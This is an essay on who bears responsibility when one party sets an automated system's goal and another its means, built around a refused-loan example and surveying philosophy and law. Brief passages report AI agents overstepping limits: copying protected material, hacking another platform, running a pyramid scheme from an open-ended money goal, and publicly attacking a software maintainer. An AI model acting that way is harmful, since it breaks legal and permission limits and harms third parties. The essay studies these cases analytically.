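# Who is responsible when one party sets an automated system's goal and another sets its means

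## How goals and means come apart, and what responsibility requires

An automated decision system is software that turns information about a person or situation into a decision, or into a recommendation that somebody approves. Banks use these systems to grant credit, employers use them to sort job applications, and public agencies use them to look for fraud. The goal-setter is the party that decides what the system should achieve and puts it to use. The means-setter, usually a developer or vendor, decides how the system pursues that goal. The two are often separate organisations, and when a decision harms someone, each can say the other was responsible for the part that caused the harm. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when it seems that someone should be held responsible for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

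### A refused loan

A lender wants to keep defaults under 4% of its loans, and therefore refuses any applicant who scores below 50. A vendor built the score from two facts about the applicant:

score = 60 + 0.5 × (income in thousands − 40) − 1.5 × (months out of work in the past three years − 2)

An applicant with an income of 42 took 12 months of parental leave during those three years, and the vendor's formula counts the leave as time out of work. The income adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 point and the leave takes off 1.5 × 10 = 15, so the applicant scores 60 + 1 − 15 = 46. The lender refuses the loan, and a loan officer signs the letter.

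The lender set the goal, and the vendor set most of the means by choosing the two inputs, their weights, and the rule that leave counts as being out of work. The lender also chose one of the means to its 4% target, the cut-off of 50. The loan officer only carried out the decision. Each party has a defence, since the lender never asked for a penalty on parents, the vendor never refused anybody, and the officer had no say in the target or the formula. If a year of leave is a poor sign of whether someone will repay, the applicant has a real grievance but no obvious person to take it to.

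### Three ways to fix the means

Nobody can tell from the formula alone how the vendor arrived at it, but what each party could have controlled and known depends on that history.

The vendor may have written the formula as a set of rules. In that case, an analyst decides from experience that long spells without work are a bad sign and types in the weight of 1.5. Anyone with access to the code can read that number, work out in advance how any applicant would score, and change the number if the results look wrong. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), describes the programmer of conventional software as controlling its behaviour in every detail, so its errors are always the programmer's. The analyst may never have worked out how the formula affects people returning from leave, but could have done so. The lender's position depends on the contract. It can ask for a different weight or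 decline to buy the score, but if the vendor keeps the formula secret, the lender sees only the results.

The numbers may instead have come from data. The vendor's engineers collect records of past borrowers, decide which facts to feed in and what counts as a default, and run a procedure that finds the weights, including the 1.5, that best separate those who repaid from those who did not. If the records put parental leave and unemployment in one category, parents get the weight that fits the unemployed, though no one at the vendor decided that they should. With two inputs, the engineers can at least read the result. A neural network is harder to read because what it has learned is stored in a large matrix of connection weights. Its makers, as Matthias points out, can feed it test cases and watch the output, but they cannot look up what it has stored or what it has missed. Some systems also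 keep learning after launch. The same applicant could then score differently in March and in June, and the vendor's tests before the sale would describe an earlier version.

European law draws a similar line. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, defines an AI system partly as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) accordingly exclude software that only executes rules written by people, although expert systems that reason from specialists' encoded knowledge do count as AI. Credit scores are hard to classify under this definition. Many lenders build them with logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from weighted inputs. In February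 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that Commission departments disagreed over whether the Act covers the method, and that the dispute had delayed the guidelines. The July 2025 version excludes regression when it serves to improve mathematical optimisation. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties responded in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the exclusion applies only in that context, and that a regression which decides who gets public benefits still falls within the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, so an account of who is responsible for the refused loan should not depend on whether the score is called AI.

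The European Commission also distinguishes a system's internal objectives from its provider's intended purpose. A credit-scoring model might be trained to make few errors on old loans, while the lender's goal is a portfolio with defaults under 4%. So a means-setter who trains a model also sets a goal of its own within the lender's.

A system can also select its means while it runs. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. An automated trading system acts without supervision but follows strategies that analysts defined beforehand. An agent built on a large language model takes a goal in ordinary language and only then works out a course of action. Foster treats the difference as a matter of degree. The range runs from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended generation,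 and at each step more of the behaviour is settled at run time.

Suppose the lender dropped the score, told such an agent to keep defaults under 4%, and gave it access to applications and bank records. The agent might search this applicant's employment history and mark down the year of leave, then handle the next file differently, so there would be no 1.5 to find and correct. Testers can inspect and test a policy fixed at design time in advance, however complicated its effects, but Foster argues that with an agent they can examine only the generator of policies. Both parties keep some control, since somebody still words the goal, chooses the tools, and sets permissions and spending limits.

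*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives a hypothetical legal example of the problem. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, which is a lawful goal, and the agent launches subordinate agents that copy large amounts of protected material. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 press report that an OpenAI agent hacked another platform by itself.

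Reed and colleagues say that the human user has "goal autonomy" and the agent has "solution autonomy". They also describe how knowledge is divided along the supply chain. Developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use the models. Users know the use and the consequences of failure, but may never hear about weaknesses found earlier in the chain. Intermediate firms, which adapt the model for a particular trade, are often smaller and less technically able than the developer. Some risks may arise only when components are combined, so no one could have found them by studying one component. This account is legal analysis rather than measurement, and a particular lender and vendor could share more information than is usual.

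### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out the usual philosophical view that a person deserves praise or blame for an action if and only if they meet both a control condition and a knowledge condition.

The control condition requires that the person could have influenced what happened. Philosophers disagree about what that takes. In one tradition, the person must have been able to do otherwise. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt replied with a story in which a man named Jones does something for his own reasons while a second man, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Black never has to step in. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that the control that matters is "guidance control". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's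 *Moral Responsibility*, a person has guidance control when the action comes from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons.

The loan officer's case shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose the bank's software would have sent the refusal whatever the officer did. An officer who read the file, agreed with the refusal and signed still guided the act of signing in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, and may have to answer for the signature even though the officer could not have prevented the refusal.

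The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what it risked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into awareness of the action under a suitable description, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives. For the vendor's analyst, this would mean knowing that the formula deducts points for parental leave, that this penalty is wrong (or at least the facts that make it wrong), that lenders will reject people because of it, and that the vendor could have excluded leave from the count. Philosophers dispute each item. Some require that the analyst foresaw this specific kind of harm, a parent being refused a loan, while others require only that the analyst foresaw that someone would lose out unfairly. Many require only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, which is much easier to satisfy.

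Ignorance excuses, but most philosophers make an exception when the ignorance is the person's own fault. Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse that causes such ignorance a "benighting act". An example is a lender throwing away the vendor's documentation unread. If blame always requires awareness, a well-known regress follows. The lender is then to blame for discarding the documentation only if it realised at the time what it was risking, or was to blame for not realising, and so on back. Michael Zimmerman and others accept the result that far fewer people are blameworthy than we suppose. Their critics answer that a person can be at fault for forgetting or failing to notice; the usual example is a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that barely monitors its system can plausibly plead ignorance, while a firm that monitors closely acquires both knowledge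 and a duty to step in. Without the exception for culpable ignorance, the excuse would reward the careless firm.

Most philosophers treat control and knowledge as separate conditions for responsibility, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* records that some treat knowledge as part of control. The distinction makes little difference in the loan case, because a lender that cannot see the formula has too little of both.

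### Cause, blame, account and liability

The question "Who is responsible for the refusal?" combines several questions, and each party's responsibility can depend on which one is being asked. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them by adapting a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. It attributes moral and legal responsibility only to people and institutions, following the standard view that software is neither a moral agent nor a legal person.

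Causal contribution is the easiest to establish. A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, and the refusal has several. The applicant scored 46 and would have passed if the cut-off had been 45. If the vendor had left parental leave out of the count, the applicant would have had no months out of work and scored 64. The applicant would also have passed with an income of 50, but nobody would blame them for earning 42. (Feature attribution, a family of techniques that divide a system's output among its inputs, is used to find contributions of this sort.) The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. If two officers each had the power to refuse and both did, neither refusal is a but-for cause. Porter and colleagues therefore prefer a broader test, on which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for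 the outcome. Both officers' refusals are causes on this test.

Blameworthiness requires much more. To be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of resentment, reproach or punishment. According to Porter and colleagues, a blameworthy person was a cause of the outcome, met the control and knowledge conditions, and fell short of a duty or a standard of care that others could reasonably expect. An analyst who saw parents' scores fall sharply in testing and shipped the formula anyway would be blameworthy. An analyst might not be blameworthy if the data never distinguished leave from unemployment, unless a competent analyst would have checked for this.

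Answerability means owing others an account of what happened and why. A person can owe one without having done anything wrong. The lender chose to judge people by this score, so the applicant can fairly ask the lender for reasons, and a good answer may clear the lender of blame. Such an account can also help prevent future mistakes, which is one reason Porter and colleagues want to keep answerability separate from blaming people.

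Liability is a legal duty to compensate or exposure to legal sanction, and it has its own rules. To win a claim in negligence, the standard civil action for carelessness in common-law countries, the applicant would have to show that a party owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the harm. Strict liability does not require fault. Vicarious liability lets a claimant hold an employer liable for an employee's civil wrong, so the lender could have to pay for something the officer did. The contract between lender and vendor gives the applicant almost no basis for a claim, because contractual duties are generally owed only between the parties who signed. A court could therefore make the lender pay even if it did nothing wrong, while an analyst who was to blame might never be taken to court.

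Holding the officer responsible is most open to abuse, because a human in the loop, who must approve or can overrule a system's output before it takes effect, is usually the easiest person to find afterwards. The officer's role includes signing letters, but that alone does not put the officer at fault. Porter and colleagues say that a duty attached to a role should be clear, suited to the context, feasible, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. A duty to catch the vendor's mistakes is not feasible for an officer with a minute per file and no access to the formula. Porter and colleagues use the terms "liability sink" and "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the legal liability or moral blame for a failure that others helped to produce. Their real example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They accept that the safety driver was negligent,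 but she alone bore liability. Prosecutors found the company not criminally liable, and it settled the family's civil claim out of court.

### Four gaps

Responsibility comes in several kinds, so it can be missing in several ways. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four of these ways in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*.

A culpability gap opens when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an avoidable crash of an automated car that no single person could have predicted or prevented. Learning systems add unpredictability and opacity, but they argue that the gap existed before these systems, because bureaucracies and corporations have long caused harm through the actions of so many people that no one person is at fault. They worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less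 care, that victims will go uncompensated, and that the public will turn its anger on a scapegoat. The loan would fall into this gap if the lender, the vendor and the officer had all taken reasonable care and still missed the penalty on parents.

The moral accountability gap concerns people's ability to explain themselves to one another. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis, and even the system's designers may be unable to help. The loan officer is in the same position if the applicant calls to ask for an explanation. Trade secrecy can produce this gap even when the formula is as simple as the vendor's.

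Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them. The private lender has no such duty, but a state agency that bought the same score for student loans would. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how discretion in such agencies has moved from case officers who met the public to programmers and data analysts whose work the public rarely sees. They add that it has often moved to private contractors, who may be unable or unwilling to explain a mistake.

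The active responsibility gap is forward-looking. It exists when the people who design or use a system do not recognise their obligation to prevent harm, or recognise it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. An engineer at the vendor who sincerely believes that the job is only to make the system accurate, and that fairness to parents is the lender's responsibility, creates this gap before anyone has applied for a loan. A loan officer who sees the problem but cannot stand up to a manager who wants the letters out by five also creates it.

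Whether the loan case contains a true responsibility gap depends partly on what one takes responsibility to be. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement about such gaps to an older one about what makes a person responsible. Some philosophers think that facts about a person's control and knowledge determine whether the person is responsible, and that resentment at best tracks those facts. Others, following P. F. Strawson, think that our practices of holding one another responsible come first and determine who is responsible. In the papers they examined, Oimann and Tollon found that only philosophers in the first group believed in the gap.

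Philosophers and lawyers have given five main answers to cases like the refused loan. Matthias holds that when a learning machine acts beyond anyone's control, sometimes nobody is responsible for what it does. Others hold that whoever sets the goal and deploys the system is responsible for the means as well. A third group holds whoever builds the means responsible. A fourth divides responsibility among everyone who contributed. A fifth expects explanation methods to identify who is responsible by showing which part of a decision caused the harm and whose part it was.

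## The view that sometimes nobody is responsible

Matthias gave the best-known argument for this view in 2004. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reduce it to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some machines learn and adjust themselves while in use, and people find it very hard, sometimes impossible, to control or predict what they do.
2. A person can be morally responsible for what a machine does if and only if people can sufficiently control and predict it.
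3. So where control or prediction falls short, no person is responsible for what the machine does.

The first premise is false for a loan formula that an analyst wrote by hand. It is more plausible for a scoring model that keeps learning after launch, or for an agent that finds its own method. The second premise is about fairness. If somebody could neither foresee nor control an event, blaming them for it looks like blaming them for bad luck. Matthias concluded that society must either give up learning machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

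Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), by elimination. Suppose a weapon that picks its own targets kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may be to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk. A machine that learns will also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. The commander sent the weapon into battle but did not choose the target, and the more the machine decides for itself, the less its choices follow from the order. That leaves the machine, which nobody can punish because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that an army fights justly only if someone can answer for the deaths it causes, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

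### Is control or knowledge really missing?

The machine is the easiest of the three to rule out. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, agrees with Matthias and Sparrow that a responsible party must be one that blame or punishment can affect, and that present machines don't meet this condition. It disagrees with them about whether the people involved are responsible.

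The chapter argues that people can be responsible for what happens after a decision even if they cannot control it. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car at that moment, yet few people would say the driver was not responsible. The driver knew a seizure was possible and what it might lead to, weighed that against the wish to drive, and chose to drive. On this view, the commander and the owner of a self-driving car are in the same position. They cannot know whether, when or where an accident will happen, but they know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen.

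Much of the dispute with Matthias therefore depends on what a person has to predict to be responsible. Under his second premise, almost every user of a learning system is excused if they have to predict the machine's particular act, but far fewer are excused if they only have to predict the kind of harm. Requiring only the kind of harm is closer to how people treat other risks, though on the chapter's account a gap can still open when nobody could have foreseen even that.

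One weakness of the epilepsy example, though, is that the driver seems blameworthy because driving was an unreasonable risk. Every driver knows that cars sometimes hit cyclists, but we don't usually blame a careful driver who hits one after a tyre bursts. Knowing about a risk may be enough to make someone answerable for taking it, but they are to blame only if they should not have taken it.

Lang and colleagues describe a case in which a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a diagnostic system reports with high confidence that it is benign. The radiologist defers to the system, which has a better record than their own, and orders no biopsy. The patient dies of the cancer. The radiologist knew that the system could make this kind of mistake, but had good reason to think it less likely to be wrong than their own judgement. Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways of denying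 that this case leaves a gap in responsibility. One is to argue that the radiologist met the standard of care, so there was no wrong for anyone to answer for. The other is to trace the error back to a person who chose to rely on the system. They find neither reply sufficient and conclude that opaque medical systems do create gaps. The first reply seems right about blame, if the system's record was as good as the example supposes, but it does not help the patient's family.

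Daniel Tigard denies the gap on different grounds in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). Tigard treats moral responsibility as a flexible process that people can extend to new technologies, not as a fixed list of conditions. The family can still demand reasons from the hospital, and the hospital can still correct the system. This is a good argument that answerability survives, but it is less persuasive about blameworthiness, because a process that always found somebody to blame would sometimes blame people who had done nothing wrong.

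### When no single mind holds the plan

In Sparrow's argument, the commander sets the goal and the programmer sets the means. His argument and Matthias's both get stronger when the goal-setter and the means-setter are separate organisations. Matthias's argument requires a machine that nobody can predict, and once two parties divide the goal from the means, even a simple formula can produce results that neither can predict. Suppose a vendor keeps its formula secret and a lender keeps its cut-off secret. Nobody could then have predicted a refusal, because that would require knowing both the formula and the cut-off.

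Intent is divided in the same way. The lender did not intend the method, and the vendor did not intend it to be used this way. Nobody planned to cut defaults by turning away parents, although the refusal looks like the result of such a plan.

This gap is easier to close than the one Matthias described, because the lender can ask about the method and the vendor can explain it. If they didn't discuss it, their ignorance may be their own fault and so may not excuse them. Discussion helps less when the lender uses an agent, because there may be no method to disclose at the time of the sale.

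Divided intention is especially awkward for criminal law because serious offences usually require both a guilty act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, paying people to register a company and organise meetings. The user is shocked to find out.

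Under English law, a person can be guilty of a crime committed through an "innocent agent", someone who does not know they are being used to commit it. In the old case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. The rule requires someone with a guilty mind, and in the pyramid scheme there may be no such person. The people the automated agent hired may believe they are doing ordinary work, the automated agent is not a legal person, the user intended no crime, and the developer did not foresee one. Prosecuting a company would not easily solve this because, as Krook notes, UK law generally finds a company's state of mind in the few senior people who represent its "controlling mind and will".

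Krook works through five scenarios with four parties in each (user, agent, developer and hired worker), which makes 20 outcomes. Only the user who deliberately orders a crime is clearly liable. Ten outcomes depend on the party's knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine Krook finds the party not liable or very unlikely to be. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine are the agent itself, which no court could convict in any scenario, and a sixth is a user who is guilty but whom the police cannot identify. The pyramid scheme is the clearest example of a real gap, and even there a prosecutor might argue that giving an agent money and an open-ended goal was reckless. Krook proposes that legislators close the gap with strict liability for users and hired workers where a risk is common knowledge, and with corporate offences for developers.

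### Responsibility voids in group decisions

Responsibility gaps can arise without machines. Suppose three managers at the lender are deciding whether to buy the vendor's score. They vote separately on whether it is accurate, lawful, and fair to parents, and their rule is to buy it if a majority says yes to each question.

| | Accurate? | Lawful? | Fair? | Own view on buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
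| First manager | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Third manager | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against, but the rule requires purchase |

The lender buys a score that all three managers think it should reject. No manager could have guaranteed a different result, because the other two could have outvoted them by voting yes throughout. If a person is responsible for an outcome only when they could have prevented it whatever the others did, nobody is responsible for this purchase. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility void.

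Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees have studied decisions of this kind. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) reports that they use a softer test, based on whether a person failed to take the action most likely to prevent the outcome. On that test the managers no longer escape responsibility, since each could have voted no on every question, though two of those votes would have been dishonest. Braham and van Hees also consider fragmentation, which is roughly when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. They prove that a procedure of this type with neither voids nor fragmentation must be a dictatorship, in which one person settles the group's decision. A lender and a vendor who really share a decision therefore cannot expect responsibility for it to fall neatly on one of them.

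Jiang and Naumov keep the stricter test but add a second level of responsibility. Two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first, and factory B sees what A did. If A dumps its waste, the fish die whatever B does. But A could not have guaranteed their survival by holding back, because B might have dumped its own. So under the strict test, nobody is responsible. If A had held back, though, B would have decided whether the fish lived, and would have been responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A "second-order" responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible.

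They prove that this search always ends if the harm was avoidable and *n* parties each act once, in a fixed order, knowing all the earlier moves. Somebody is then responsible at some order no higher than *n*. They also prove that checking whether orders up to *d* are enough is Π₂d₊₁-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem with 2*d* + 1 alternating layers of "for every choice" and "there is a choice". Computer scientists expect such problems to get harder with each layer.

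Real lenders and vendors rarely meet these conditions. They repeatedly revise their products and policies, and they hide things from each other. Jiang and Naumov cite a more general result by Shi that allows repeated moves, but the order needed can then rise to one less than the number of ways the process could unfold. The void in the river example also depends heavily on the strict test. Most people would blame factory A for dumping its waste, and the broader causal test that Porter and colleagues prefer counts A as a cause.

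### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove an impossibility theorem about people and AI agents that react to each other in a loop. They treat responsibility as a quantity to divide among individuals, under four rules:

- Only those who affected the outcome get a share.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
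- At least one share is more than trivial.
- The shares add up to 1.

They measure each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the share of its behaviour that falls outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is the share of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer. Let Λ be the lowest product among the agents in the loop. Under their assumptions, some outcomes depend only on the loop, and nobody in it can foresee those outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest loop has *k* members, their shares add up to at most *k*(1 − Λ). The total has to be 1, so no division can satisfy the rules when

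Λ > 1 − 1/*k*.

With three members, the limit is about 0.667. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through the examples of a hospital, where Λ is 0.175, and a trading firm, where it is 0.621, both below the limit. A legislature that reviews AI drafts without feeding anything back has no loop, so the theorem does not apply to it. The shares fall short of full responsibility only when they raise the trading agents' autonomy until Λ reaches 0.7. Each of the three members can then take on at most 0.3, or 0.9 in total, so a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. They chose all of these values for illustration. Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems confirm that the mathematics is consistent, but they say the tests do not show how well the model fits real deployments.

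The theorem also doesn't cover the loan score, because the score goes to the officer and the system gets no feedback. If an agent adapted to the officer's overrides, the two would form a loop with a limit of 0.5.

Some of the assumptions are doubtful for real organisations. The model requires feedback to settle into a single stable result and the pattern of who influences whom to stay fixed during the analysis. The proof also depends on nobody outside the loop affecting the outcomes in question. But a vendor that builds and updates an agent affects what the loop does, as does a manager who can switch it off, and many would hold them responsible first.

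The rule about foresight is even harder to accept. Under this rule, a driver, alone on the road, who knowingly takes a one-in-twenty risk of hitting a pedestrian and does hit one bears at most 5% of the responsibility. The other 95% belongs to nobody, although no AI was involved. Courts do not limit blame this way, and they can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have affected the outcome. Their theorem shows that four particular rules conflict, and an organisation above the limit can respond by dropping the rule about foresight.

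### "No One to Blame"

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) study the question through texts and interviews. They define accountability as having to explain one's conduct to a body that can question and judge it and impose consequences, which is closer to answerability than to blame. They ask when nobody can be held accountable in this sense, however hard people try.

They began with 15 papers, chosen from a database search and the papers' citations, and sorted 315 passages by the obstacle each described. They then reanalysed 27 interviews they had conducted for a broader project on AI accountability. Thirteen of the interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven legal and seven sociotechnical. They ended up with 20 conditions in nine categories, including responsibility spread along a supply chain, opaque systems, unclear rules, and the fact that software cannot be sued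 or feel remorse. Two conditions came up only in the interviews, one of which was that people who build or run AI systems often don't know which standards apply to them.

Finally, Nguyen and colleagues turned their list of conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. An OpenClaw agent had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running it. Using the project's documentation, the maintainer's account and a security analysis, they found 17 of the 20 conditions.

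That is a high score, but the researchers picked an extreme case and acknowledge that this may partly explain the result. They had also designed the interviews for other purposes, and one person coded all the transcripts, though the team reviewed the codes together. The matplotlib case itself does not show that nobody was responsible. Somebody had set the agent running, and for a week the problem was finding that person.

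The title is also stronger than the findings. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a scale, and new rules or incentives could in principle change most of them. Existing measures, such as naming the person in charge, are enough for some. Accountability is impossible in any arrangement only at the far end of the scale, because the party people want to hold to account is a machine. The researchers suggest that even then lawmakers can make people liable regardless of fault.

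### Would a gap be a problem?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps: What Is the Problem?* (2022), Peter Königs argues that believers in responsibility gaps have not made clear when one occurs, and that even if gaps do occur, it is unclear why they should worry us. One common worry comes from John Danaher, who argued in 2016 that people look to the law to punish wrongdoers and may lose trust in it when there is nobody to punish. According to Gogoshin's *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (2024), Königs answers that sanctions meant to prevent future harm can satisfy the public's wish for justice without anyone having to deserve them.

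*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes a similar case about prevention. If a hiring system ignores women's applications, a programmer may be able to fix it without anyone being punished. The refused loan applicant might also be content if the vendor corrected the formula and the lender looked at the application again. The chapter also argues that a community can honour a victim without blaming anyone, for example by holding a funeral. This is less convincing, because the chapter itself describes punishment as a way of affirming that the victim suffered a wrong, and a funeral does not do that.

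Gogoshin accepts that the gaps exist but denies that AI creates a new problem or worsens an old one. Gogoshin argues that praise and blame were already hard to justify, because it is doubtful that anyone truly deserves them and because blaming people can do harm. This argument will not reassure readers who think people sometimes deserve blame.

Danaher goes furthest, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that we should welcome some responsibility gaps, despite the earlier worry about punishment. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails somebody, as when doctors have one intensive-care bed for two patients. Whoever makes such a choice carries a heavy burden. Handing the choice to another person only moves the burden, but handing it to a machine could relieve everyone of it, if we accept that nobody is then responsible.

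A responsibility gap brings relief only if it is real. Lang and colleagues report Ezio Di Nucci's view that clinicians who let software allocate scarce resources by lottery are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. If Di Nucci is right, the clinicians have only hidden the burden from themselves. In any case, Danaher's argument does not cover the refused loan. A better formula would not have counted parental leave as unemployment, and the refusal involved no tragic choice between two people with equal claims.

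### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars one argument that nobody is responsible. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers both the party that set the system's goal and the party that set its means.

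The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no case in which this argument had succeeded. Its example of a failed attempt is Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount. The airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

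Technet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would keep out legitimate evidence about how a system had behaved. The final text addresses this by allowing defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also pointed out that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim.

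AB 316 therefore still lets defendants blame each other. Suppose the applicant sues in California after an agent marked down the year of leave. The lender cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent acted alone. It can still argue that it could not have foreseen a penalty on parents and that the vendor was more at fault for selling an agent with that tendency. The vendor can reply that it never foresaw this use and that the lender chose the target. The law does not cover criminal cases such as Krook's pyramid scheme. If the lender and the vendor both took reasonable care, a negligence claim against either would fail, as it would have before the law.

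## The view that whoever sets the goal and uses the system answers

Some philosophers and courts argue that a party that sets a goal and puts a system to work on it is responsible for the means the system uses. On this view, the lender could not defend itself by blaming the vendor. AB 316 stops the lender from blaming the machine but leaves that defence open.

The argument starts from the lender's choice to replace its staff's judgement with a score, which it made for its own profit. The lender knew how a refusal can harm an applicant, and it could stop using the score at any time. The applicant has never dealt with the vendor and may not know it exists. All of this is true even if nobody at the lender has seen the formula.

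Another argument for this view concerns incentives. A company is liable for the mistakes of the writers and lawyers it employs. Schneier (2026) points out in *AI and Liability* that if it weren't liable when software made the same mistakes, it would have a reason beyond cost to replace its staff with software. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) argue in *Responsibility Before Freedom* that holding users responsible also indirectly pushes developers to make safer machines. That works only if buyers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one, which is hard for a lender that cannot see the formula.

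### Tools and supervised agents

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson bluntly argues that machines are tools. By "slaves" Bryson means owned servants that are not persons. People determine what a robot does, either by programming its behaviour or by deciding how it will learn. Bryson concludes that holding the robot responsible is a mistake that lets its owners and makers avoid responsibility.

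In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), Deborah Johnson agrees that computers are not responsible, but she does not treat them as neutral. Designers build purposes into a system, and those purposes shape what its users do with it. Johnson argues that when someone acts with a computer, the result depends on the user, the designer and the system together.

The tool view rules out holding the machine responsible but leaves two candidates, the lender and the vendor. Someone who swings a hammer chooses both what to hit and how to hit it, but the lender chose only the goal, and the vendor chose most of the rest. Showing that the lender should answer for the vendor's choices requires a further argument.

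Sven Nyholm offers a version of this view in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He accepts that a self-driving car is an agent in a limited sense, since it pursues a goal and adjusts to its surroundings. But he argues that it acts in collaboration with the people who start it, supervise it and can stop it, and that those people are responsible for what it does. To identify them, he asks who can take over or switch off the machine, whose preferences it follows, and who is best placed to monitor it.

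For the refused loan, most of these questions lead to the lender, but the question about monitoring may not. If the vendor retrains the score every month and the lender sees only the results, the vendor does much of the supervising. Nyholm similarly distinguishes cars with driver assistance, which the driver supervises, from fully automated cars, where a manufacturer that monitors and updates them takes over part of that role. His account therefore supports holding the lender responsible only while the lender really supervises the system.

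Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that if responsibility belongs to a whole collaboration, its members may take the blame for things they did not do, or nobody may take responsibility because everybody shares it. This is a fair worry about collective responsibility in general, but it is less of a problem for Nyholm, who uses questions to pick out particular people.

### Delegation and unforeseen harm

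Supervision is least useful when the supervisor has no warning. Porter (2021) addresses these cases in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. In one example, a care home manager introduces robots that help residents stand up. Gerontologists and physical therapists helped develop the robots, which adapt to each resident. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

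Porter grants that nobody controlled or foresaw the harm, and that nobody was obviously negligent. Matthias would call this a responsibility gap. Porter disagrees and, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, separates attributability from blameworthiness. Porter attributes the harm to the people who decided to delegate the task, which means that others may judge them morally for it. Porter treats delegation as an exception to the control and knowledge conditions for attributability. Those people are also to blame if, in deciding to delegate, they were negligent, left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or had a purpose that did not justify imposing the risk on others.

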